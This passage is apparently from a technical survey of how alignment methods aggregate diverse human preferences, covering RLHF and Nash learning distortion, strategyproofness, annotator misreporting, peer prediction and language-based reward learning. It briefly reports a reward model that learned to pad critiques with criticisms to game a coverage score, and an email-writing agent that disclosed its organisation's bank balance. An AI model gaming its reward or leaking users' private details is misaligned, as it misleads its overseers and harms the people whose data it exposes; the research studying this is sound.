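An example shows why no method can avoid some loss. Let η be 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer averages 0.2 and every other answer averages 0.08. But the minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority only weakly prefers the others, so every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50. Slightly adjusting the group sizes makes the splits exact. With many answers and one comparison per person, a method can then only guess which answer is special. Several comparisons per person could reveal it, but Gölz and colleagues prove that even then the same limit applies to Nash learning and RLHF.

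Nash learning reaches this limit because its policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every policy within the drift limit, including the one with the highest average welfare. Gölz and colleagues show that a win rate also restricts average welfare:

win rate of X over Y − ½ ≤ η × (¼ × welfare of X − ℓ × welfare of Y), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½) / η

If X is the Nash policy and Y is the best one, the left side is at least zero. The best policy's welfare is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. With η = 5, this factor is 2.53, so Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average.

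RLHF's exponential loss arises in a more unusual situation. Here is a version with η = 5:

| Answer | Value to 97.5% of people | Value to 2.5% | Average value | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose C makes up 99.8% of the answers in the comparison pool, and A and B 0.1% each. Almost all the data on A and B then come from comparisons with C, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A. This does no harm if the policy can give C. If the starting model almost never gives C and the drift limit keeps it that way, only A and B are left, and RLHF favours B, which is about an eighth as good as A. With η = 10, the same construction can make A about 600 times as good as B. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 71% of the time. RLHF's loss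 can be unbounded when the two answers in a pair are not independent draws from the pool.

These worst cases therefore depend on comparing answers that differ greatly from the starting model's own. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues proved that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied RLHF with a cap on the fitted rewards and showed that, when the compared answers come from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They also concluded that the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

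This largely supports the usual practice of comparing a model's own independent answers. It doesn't apply to data such as Community Alignment, where the answers were deliberately varied and so are neither independent nor typical of the model. Developers who collect varied answers to learn about neglected tastes may therefore have more reason to consider Nash learning.

Distortion also depends on where the scale of values starts. If every value were one point higher, between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, no method's distortion could exceed 2. Comparisons can't determine this starting point, so distortion is better for comparing methods than for predicting how much welfare users of a real chatbot lose.

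### A guarantee for every group

Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population's average, so a particular group can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once by letting the policy use information about each user, such as account settings. If half of users value only A and the other half value only B, any single lottery gives an average welfare of 0.5, while a policy that can distinguish the two types gives 1.

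If groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one. But a user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, and 20 overlapping groups allow about a million combinations of membership. The new method keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. Each comparison a user makes updates the lotteries for all of that user's groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough users and only one comparison from each, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

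A test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and to measure welfare. For each of six groups, the ratio reported is the welfare from the group's best single lottery divided by the welfare it actually got, and lower is better. The worst-off group's ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random and 1.28 with Nash learning, so Nash learning served that group less well than random choice.

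The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, and included groups with unusual tastes, which makes a large improvement more likely. The method also protects only the groups that the developer names in advance.

### Answers in proportion to their support

Without a drift penalty, Nash learning still collapses in the 51-to-49 example and always gives answer A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes giving each answer roughly as often as people rank it first.

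Win rates set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first, though they don't determine the exact share. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other answer, so this share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. The table compares the results with those of the other methods when there is no drift penalty.

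| Crowd | First choices | RLHF | Maximal lottery | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie (A, B) | 51%, 49% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 51%, 49% |
| Five annotators (A, B, C) | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| Tourists (romance, art, food) | 40%, 30%, 30% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 30%, 30% |

The rule is exact in these cases but not in general. If half of people rank three answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B, every pair ties and the rule gives each answer a third of the time, although nobody ranks A first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on win rates can always be exact. They also prove that proportionality conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. In the five-annotator example, always giving A means the 40% who rank B first never get their first choice.

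An adjustable version of the rule moves gradually from proportional answers towards majority winners. The researchers tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They scored proportionality by the film picked least often relative to its share of first choices, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that some people's favourite is never picked. The fully proportional rule scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. People preferred the proportional rule's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

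In a language model test with ten colours, the proportional rule scored only 0.09 and direct preference optimisation scored 0. On prompts where simulated annotators preferred different writing styles, the proportional rule scored 0.50 and direct preference optimisation scored 0.38, with almost equal win rates. These results suggest that training a language model to give proportional answers is harder than calculating the proportions.

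Even exact proportionality has drawbacks. If 73% of users prefer answer A and 27% prefer answer B, always giving A suits the user 73% of the time, but mixing the answers in proportion suits them only 61% of the time, because many users get the answer the other group prefers. Proportionality also treats errors the same way as tastes. If 20% of people prefer an answer that names the wrong president, the model should give that answer 20% of the time under this rule.

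A developer could instead choose what share of replies should be, for instance, religious or secular, and impose those shares on a policy trained by RLHF. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the training objective falls least when the developer changes how often each kind of reply appears but keeps the relative probabilities of replies within each kind. The objective then falls by β times the KL divergence of the new shares from the old. With β = 0.1, raising religious replies from 1% to 30% lowers the objective by only about 0.08 points of reward.

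### A small set of rewards

Randomising among answers can produce a policy with no consistent outlook. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several rewards, each with its own ranking of answers and its own weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the rewards that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. Two opposite rewards weighted 0.73 and 0.27 reproduce the 73-to-27 split, and three equally weighted rewards reproduce the three-annotator cycle.

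The method needs several judgements per pair, but it doesn't need to know who made them:

1. Train a reward model to match the share of annotators who preferred each answer.
2. Calculate how far the current set's prediction is from the real share on every pair.
3. Train another reward model on those errors.
4. Add it to the set, recalculate all the weights, and return to step 2.

For the pair where 73% of people prefer A and 27% prefer B, the first reward scores A higher and predicts that 100% prefer A, which is 27 points too high. The second reward learns to score B higher, and the new weights correct the error.

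Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small, approximately calibrated set always exists. Halving the average squared error requires at most about twice as many rewards. They also show how to remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of accuracy.

In one experiment, eight rewards were trained on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, two to four rewards were enough to get a lower squared error than the best possible single reward, and the improvement levelled off at around six rewards.

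However, the test treats a single reward as predicting 100% support for its preferred answer, although an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities. Even two exactly opposite rewards with equal weights, which predict 50% on every pair, could pass. If m is the share of annotators in the majority, then

their error − the single reward's error = (m − ½)² − (1 − m)² = m − ¾

This useless set therefore wins whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so success on those datasets shows little. Success shows more on a set of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%, although the rewards trained on that set were also the most alike.

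Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that the rewards match real people's outlooks. In the crowd where half the people rank the answers B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, two equally weighted rewards that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A would be perfectly calibrated. But neither reward puts B first, although half the people do. Halpern and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest collecting rankings, or choices from sets of more than two answers.

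After training one policy per reward, a developer can show users answers from several policies, combine those answers into one, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. The researchers caution that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested questions than reproducing the population's split.

### A reward for each person

Personal rewards could give both the 73 and the 27 what they want every time. They also avoid comparing one person's gains with another's, because choosing the best answer for one user requires only that user's ranking. But most people provide too few judgements to train a reward model of their own.

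Low-rank reward models solve this by building everyone's reward from the same few components. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the general form, where v₁ to v_K are the shared components and w₁ to w_K are one person's weights:

personal reward = w₁ × v₁(answer) + … + w_K × v_K(answer)

If one component measured brevity and another warmth, a person who wants short, formal replies would have a positive weight on brevity and a negative weight on warmth. Learned components often have no such clear meaning. Training fits the components and everybody's weights together, using comparisons that record which annotator made them. For a new user, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that user's weights. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough for this.

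If the original annotators didn't differ on some taste, the components may miss it, and then no choice of weights could express it for a new user.

Personal rewards may also restrict the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey. Someone with a mistaken belief could get a chatbot that repeats it. This is one reason the 2025 paper on calibrated rewards keeps its set of rewards small. A developer could also personalise length and tone but hold everyone's answers to the same standard of accuracy.

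Some decisions can't be personal. An online community needs one moderation rule, and a donated kidney can go to only one patient. For such cases, Freedman proposes using personal rewards as a jury. A language model writes a varied set of possible decisions, each juror's reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because it keeps near-copies of a decision from splitting its support. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the developer can see who is on the jury, how each juror voted and which rule decided the result.

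To account for changing values, the developer also occasionally asks new people a few of the original questions, fits their weights and adds them to the jury. Freedman tested this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to concerns such as equality, authority and purity. Changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The simulation shows that the system works as designed, but it doesn't show that ten comparisons capture a real person's moral views well enough for the system to vote on their behalf.

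Freedman suggests that a jury may also be harder to exploit than a single reward, because an answer needs votes from many jurors. But the jurors all share the same components, so an answer that exploits a flaw in one component could get many votes at once.

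## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

The methods so far assume that annotators answer sincerely, if sometimes carelessly. But an annotator who wants the trained system to behave in a certain way may do better by answering falsely. In the five-annotator example, the standard method puts B first, with a total win rate of 1.4 to A's 1.2. Suppose two of the three people who rank the options A, B, C pretend to rank them A, C, B. They now choose C over B, but their answers about A stay the same. B's win rate against C falls from 100% to 60%, its total falls to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. With β = 0.1, the trained model then gives A about 15 times as often as B, instead of strongly favouring B.

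Voting theorists call this burying. If only one annotator does it, the result is a tie. Burying can also backfire. If all three bury B, and the other two try to stop A by falsely reporting the ranking C, B, A, then C wins with a score of 1.4, although all five people prefer B to C.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always choose a Condorcet winner. Such a rule would choose A here if everyone answered honestly, so the three would have no reason to lie, although somebody would have a reason to lie in other elections.

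### What strategyproofness costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule chooses one winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one person's first choice always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two options, which is strategyproof. Choosing the winner by lottery helps only a little, because a strategyproof lottery must pick at random among rules that each either depend on one person's ranking or can choose only between two fixed options.

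Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carried the theorem over to RLHF. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that a strategic annotator judges comparisons using weights other than their own.

In one of their examples, a balanced answer has half a unit each of two features, here called detail and warmth, and a detailed answer has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. One annotator values only detail and the other only warmth. The balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each, so a method that maximises total welfare chooses it. But if the first annotator claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced answer seems worth nothing to them. The detailed answer then has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.5, and the first annotator gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5. A similar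 lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because pretending to get nothing from the balanced answer makes the first annotator look worst off.

A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine of ten annotators value one answer at 1 each, and the tenth gets nothing from it. A second answer is worth 0.01 to the tenth and nothing to the rest, and it is full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the tenth annotator claims to love exclamation marks enough to outweigh the other nine, an existing method that maximises estimated total welfare picks the second answer, and welfare falls from 9 to 0.01. To make this claim, the annotator only has to pick the answer with more exclamation marks every time, because the Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose.

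Preventing all such lies can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. For example, ten annotators might each have a favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise has a total welfare of 9.9. A dictator, whether fixed or drawn by lot, would choose their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Rules limited to two fixed options do no better when there are many possible compromises, because those two options will rarely include the right one.

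### Taking the median, cautiously

Their remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this bound by restricting the problem. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make an annotator's recorded choices most probable.)

1. Fit a separate linear reward to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Around each annotator's estimated weights, mark out the range of weights that their data leave plausible.
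3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Doing this for every plausible set of weights gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Combining annotators' weights by taking the median stops people from gaining by exaggeration. If five annotators' weights on brevity are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first annotator reports −20 instead, the average drops to −3 but the median stays at 1. That annotator could move the median only by reporting a number above 1, which would move it further from their true weight of −2.

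This reasoning treats each feature separately, so the method must assume that the developer can raise or lower any feature of a policy without affecting the others. Every combination must be possible, such as brief and warm or brief and cold. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative.

Without that assumption, an annotator can again gain by lying. Suppose the only choices are a detailed answer, with one unit of detail, and a warm one, with one unit of warmth. Three annotators' weights are 2, 3 and 1 for detail and 3, 1 and 1.8 for warmth. The medians are 2 and 1.8, so the method picks the detailed answer. The first annotator prefers the warm one, and can get it by claiming not to care about detail, which lowers the median for detail to 1. Real answers often involve trade-offs like this, such as between being very short and being very thorough.

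If the method knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof under the assumption. With estimated weights it is only approximately so, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

largest gain from lying ≈ κ × √(d / n)

largest loss of welfare ≈ √(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per annotator and k the number of annotators. κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the developer might choose, and the last term has a similar factor. Halving the possible gain from lying takes four times as many comparisons from each annotator. In the welfare bound, doubling the number of annotators shrinks the first term, but each annotator must then make four times as many comparisons to keep the second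 term from growing, which is eight times as many in total.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the crowd grows, which happens when tastes are symmetric. In the college example, the median student loses a point from reading about the Pell Grant, although the average effect is positive, so the method would leave the grant out no matter how many students were asked.

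### When the standard method is already strategyproof

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about a different kind of system, which chooses between two given options at a time, at the rates the fitted reward model predicts. For this system, ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always choose what they value more and the training questions have the same mix as the later ones.

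The five-annotator example shows why. Suppose one of the three people who rank A first values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. If the system faces each pair once, honest answers lead it to choose A 1.2 times on average, B 1.4 times and C 0.4 times, which is worth 3.8 to this person. If two of the three bury B, the system chooses A 1.2 times, B once and C 0.8 times, which is worth 3.4. The only effect of burying B is that the system chooses C over B more often.

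The result applies to a system that helps decide which of two patients gets a kidney, but not to a chatbot that can write any answer and has learned, with a small β, to give the highest-scoring one. For the chatbot, pushing B's score below A's changes nearly every reply, so an annotator can gain by burying B.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if every question draws on the same mix of annotators, the pooled method has the same effect on everyone's welfare as choosing an annotator at random for each question and following their preference. Lying can't help an annotator, since their report matters only when they are chosen. The drawback is that strong feelings count for no more than weak ones, and in the worst case the method achieves almost none of the possible improvement over tossing a coin. On real preferences about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss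 was limited, but some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators who supplied the chatbot data did worse than they would have with coin tosses.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile when the voting rule does not. The classic scheme, named VCG after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, charges each participant the amount by which their report reduces everyone else's welfare. In the example with detail and warmth, the first annotator's lie reduces the second's welfare by 0.5, so the first would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. The first annotator would pay nothing for an honest report, because it doesn't reduce the second's welfare.

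*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies payments of this type to groups that share one language model. It also proves that, without payments, when training maximises total welfare, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values the outcomes it likes less, which is similar to burying. The scheme requires participants to value the model's behaviour in money. This may be reasonable for companies that commission a model together, but the scheme is harder to apply to annotators, who expect to be paid.

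Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers fit with other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts it to pairwise comparisons. When an annotator says that A is better than B, the payment depends on two other people's answers, one comparing A with a third item, C, and the other comparing B with C. The annotator earns 2 if A beat C and C beat B, loses 2 if B beat C and C beat A, and otherwise gets nothing. If the annotator says that B is better, the signs reverse.

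For example, suppose an annotator believes that everyone's choices follow rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B. Saying that A is better than B earns 0.49 on average, and saying that B is better loses 0.49. If everyone picks the first item listed, the bonuses and penalties cancel and nobody earns anything. Answering honestly earns at least as much as any other strategy that everyone might adopt and stick to, although reversing every answer would earn the same. On data about sushi and music preferences, which don't fully meet the scheme's assumptions, the incentives still favored honest answers.

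The scheme assumes that annotators perceive one shared quality and care only about their pay. Someone who prefers B, but knows that most people prefer A, expects to lose 0.49 by reporting B. So although peer prediction can discourage lazy clicking, it gives people with minority tastes a reason to lie. It also won't stop someone from misreporting if they care more about changing the model than about a small bonus.

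Other researchers have tried to relax the remaining assumptions. The usual guarantee requires everyone to start with the same beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this unrealistic and relies instead on a large and diverse pool of participants. Because bonuses often depend on passing a threshold, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for yes-or-no answers in which honesty remains best for anyone who prefers a higher score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) describes payments that should reward effort as well as honesty, but had yet to prove that they work.

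### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments bring complicated billing. They reward annotators with influence instead. In each round, annotators report how likely the first of two answers is to be the preferred one. The developer combines the reports, trains and releases the model, and then observes which answer customers actually preferred. Each annotator's weight changes as follows:

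new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

An annotator who believes the chance is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and 0.30 from exaggerating to 1. With α = 0.12, roughly the recommended value for five annotators and 100 rounds, the honest annotator ends up with about three times the exaggerator's weight. Hao and Duan prove that the combined reports become nearly as accurate, per round, as those of the best annotator, which simple averaging doesn't achieve.

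The proof assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible over the whole period. An annotator who cares about the model's behaviour could instead build up weight by reporting honestly, then misreport once their reports have more influence. The method also needs customers to reveal a correct answer. If 73% of them prefer A, the best report is 0.73 whatever the annotator thinks, so the method rewards annotators for predicting customers' preferences rather than reporting their own. Hao and Duan tested it only on randomly generated preferences.

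### Who would misreport, and whether anyone has

There seems to be no documented case of annotators giving false comparisons to steer a deployed model. Hired annotators have little reason to do so, because they rarely learn how a developer uses their judgements and often apply someone else's standards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and that they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than about 75% of the time. A contractor hired this way has more to gain from guessing what the employer wants, which is also misreporting, than from trying to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) designs its monitoring and pay for annotators without assuming bad intent.

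Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Those who believed they were training an AI refused unfair splits more often, even when it cost them money, and kept doing so after the training ended. They were trying to teach the AI rather than outvote anybody, and their choices may have expressed sincere ideals.

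Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and varied what they told its users. People who expected personalised recommendations interacted with it about 40% more than those who thought the researchers were studying general tastes. Nearly half said they act strategically in real life, and some ignore songs they like so that they don't hear too many similar ones. This is close to misreporting, but these users were shaping their own recommendations, whereas one person among millions has almost no effect on a shared chatbot.

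Organised groups could have more effect. In a simulation for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change a public chatbot ranking that lacked defences. Groups could also try to influence the models themselves, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help shape OpenAI's models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. However, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, found that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage only simple judgements of performance. Some users also have a motive. When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, protests led it to keep the older model for paying customers (Fortune, 2026), though those users complained openly and had no need for false ratings.

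The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody misreports, because a careful liar is hard to detect. Someone who always chooses C over B to help A gives the same answer when asked again, so a repeat test would record a persistent preference. Cai and Li's proposed filter for ordinary users would also miss someone who favours the stronger model on most questions and lies only on the few they care about.

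## What can written and spoken feedback add to pairwise choices?

A comparison doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer, how strongly they felt, or what they would have liked better than either answer. Without the reason, a developer can't easily tell a strategic choice from a sincere one. The annotator who preferred the reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa could have written that only the correct name mattered, that the other reply was useless, and that a shorter reply would have been better than both.

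A pairwise choice doesn't record the reason for it, which causes trouble because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wants small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

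Written explanations, like those in Community Alignment, could fill these gaps. But the developer has to decide how to convert the words into the numbers that training requires.

### Turning a remark into a reward

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used remarks such as "move farther from the stove" to teach a robot arm. Their method first learns what such remarks mean from pairs of recorded movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns each movement into a list of numbers, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of the same length. Training makes the sentence's list point in the same direction as the change from the first movement's list to the second's. This step uses no preferences, since "faster" describes a difference whether or not anyone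 wants it.

A user then watches one movement and types a remark. Adding the remark's numbers to the movement's gives an imaginary movement with the requested change. Two losses train the reward, both based on the Bradley–Terry formula:

explicit loss = −ln P(imagined movement preferred to the original)

implicit loss = average of −ln P(imagined movement preferred to one changed by a different remark)

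The explicit loss trains the reward to score the requested change as an improvement. The implicit loss trains it to score that change above others the user could have requested, since the one they chose is probably worth more. For example, suppose the user asks the arm to move away from the stove, and the current reward rises by 0.5 for that change and by 2 for moving faster. The explicit loss is only 0.47, because the reward already scores the requested change as an improvement. The implicit loss, with "move faster" as the alternative, is 1.70, so it corrects the reward more. In simulations, the two losses together worked better than either alone.

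The implicit loss assumes that people mention whatever would help most, but they may mention what they noticed last or what is easiest to put into words. The simulated users couldn't reveal this problem because they were most likely to mention the feature with the largest value of importance multiplied by shortfall.

In the 2024 user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries with remarks and 20 with comparisons. Remarks scored 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions and took 11.3% less time per query, including typing. Some of that saving probably came from watching one movement per query instead of two. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, and only one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six). The study shows that people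 can teach a robot quickly with words. However, everyone had the same instruction to avoid the pan, so it doesn't show how to combine feedback from people who want different things.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, developed the method further. Two other projects use words to work out which features of a task matter. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined remarks with physical corrections, such as a driver's nudge of the steering wheel. A nudge away from some traffic cones may also take the car away from a puddle, so the nudge alone doesn't show which one the driver cares about. One language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. Another suggests how far each weight should shift, and with what confidence. Under the method's assumptions, the best update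 for each feature is

change in weight = (c + m / s²) / (1 / v + 1 / s²)

Here, c is how much the nudge changed the feature, m is the suggested shift, s² is the uncertainty about that shift, and v sets how freely the weight can move. Suppose the nudge changes the distances to the cones and the puddle by one unit each. If the driver says nothing and v = 1 for both features, both weights rise by 1. If the driver adds "stay away from the cones", the puddle's v might drop to 0.01, so its weight would rise by only 0.01. In simulations, the method cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with physical corrections alone.

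*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses typed corrections to edit the list of features itself. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the laptop to the list, broaden that feature to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl. FLEX then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. Twelve people tried FLEX and two simpler methods, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant. The researchers again chose the preferences that participants had to teach.

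Participants in the 2024 study and the FLEX study typed their feedback. Researchers have tried speech mainly for directing robots. In *Interactive Language* (2023), people talked a robot through tasks as it moved, and in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), they corrected a robot aloud. Yang and colleagues point out that such systems treat words as instructions or corrections and don't learn a reward from them.

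### Training a reward model on critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train them only on whether the verdict is right, and a model can get half of its verdicts right by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a poor critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes people's written critiques, and counted a model's critique as poor if it didn't match the human one. The critique was poor for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a smaller model trained only on verdicts.

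Their remedy rewards the critique as well:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match the human one
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is at most 1

Another language model extracts the main points of the model's critique and the human's, then calculates an F1 score, which must exceed 0.5. The score combines the share of the model's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the model covered. If the model makes four points and two of them are among the human's three, the shares are 50% and 67%, and the F1 score is 0.57. Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding only the share of the human's points covered, but the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could.

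Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted how well the reward model's critique would have matched a human one. The researchers kept retraining the second model on the pairs with human critiques, because the reward model's writing changed during training and made old predictions unreliable.

The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% across seven tests of agreement with known preferences, compared with 61.6% when trained without the critique bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) The difference was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot. Four language model judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. The critiques also became more specific, with words such as "unusable" and "incorrect"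 instead of "comprehensive" and "clear".

This method treats the human critique as the correct answer. If one annotator prefers a reply for its accuracy and another prefers it for its tone, but the recorded critique is about accuracy, a model gets no bonus for generating a critique that praises the tone. The bonus can therefore favour one group's reasons even when everyone agrees on which reply is better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their critiques may not suit populations with different preferences.

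### Keeping several people's comments in view

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps each annotator's comments separate. It studies AI agents that write emails and messages for a user and may reveal private details they found while working on the task. In one test case, an agent asking a foundation for a grant also disclosed its organisation's bank balance. What counts as a leak depends on people's expectations, so human judgement is the only answer key.

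The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotator marked whether either message leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained why. Two annotators agreed on 78% of leak labels and 78% of preferences.

Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of using these annotations to train small agents:

- **In view.** A language model compares the agent's new messages while reading every annotator's labels and comments on the two original messages for that task. Its instructions warn that annotators may disagree or miss things, and tell it to use its own judgement.
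- **Distilled.** A reward model first learns from annotations across the whole training set. It then scores new messages without seeing any annotations.

Each cell below gives the share of messages with neither fault, then the share that omitted something needed.

| Agent | Before training | Distilled | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19%, 49% | 26%, 60% | 27%, 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13%, 41% | 18%, 59% | 28%, 49% |
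| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 19%, 53% | 26%, 62% | 33%, 51% |

Keeping the annotations in view gave better results for all three agents. The distilled reward reduced leaks at least as much for two of them, but largely by making them leave things out.

However, the distilled reward model learned only from preferences and leak labels, without the written explanations or the omission labels, which the researchers considered too sparse to train on. The result therefore can't separate the benefit of having comments available during scoring from the benefit of having more information. The evaluation also used language models that read human annotations for each test task, much like the winning reward. Distillation does have a practical advantage, because a distilled model can score tasks that nobody has annotated.

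Seeing comments also helps language models judge more consistently. When four leading models looked for leaks, their average agreement with one another rose from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this increase may have come simply from reading the same comments. A stricter test compared the models' judgments with the researchers' own careful labels for 30 tasks. Agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the models could read annotations of the other message in the pair.

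The comments stay separate only until the language model combines them into a score. If two people object and one doesn't, the model has to weigh them against each other, and nobody has written down the rule it follows. A Borda count is at least a known rule that a developer can examine. Tamber and colleagues themselves warn that a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement about privacy.

### Whether reasons help to combine people

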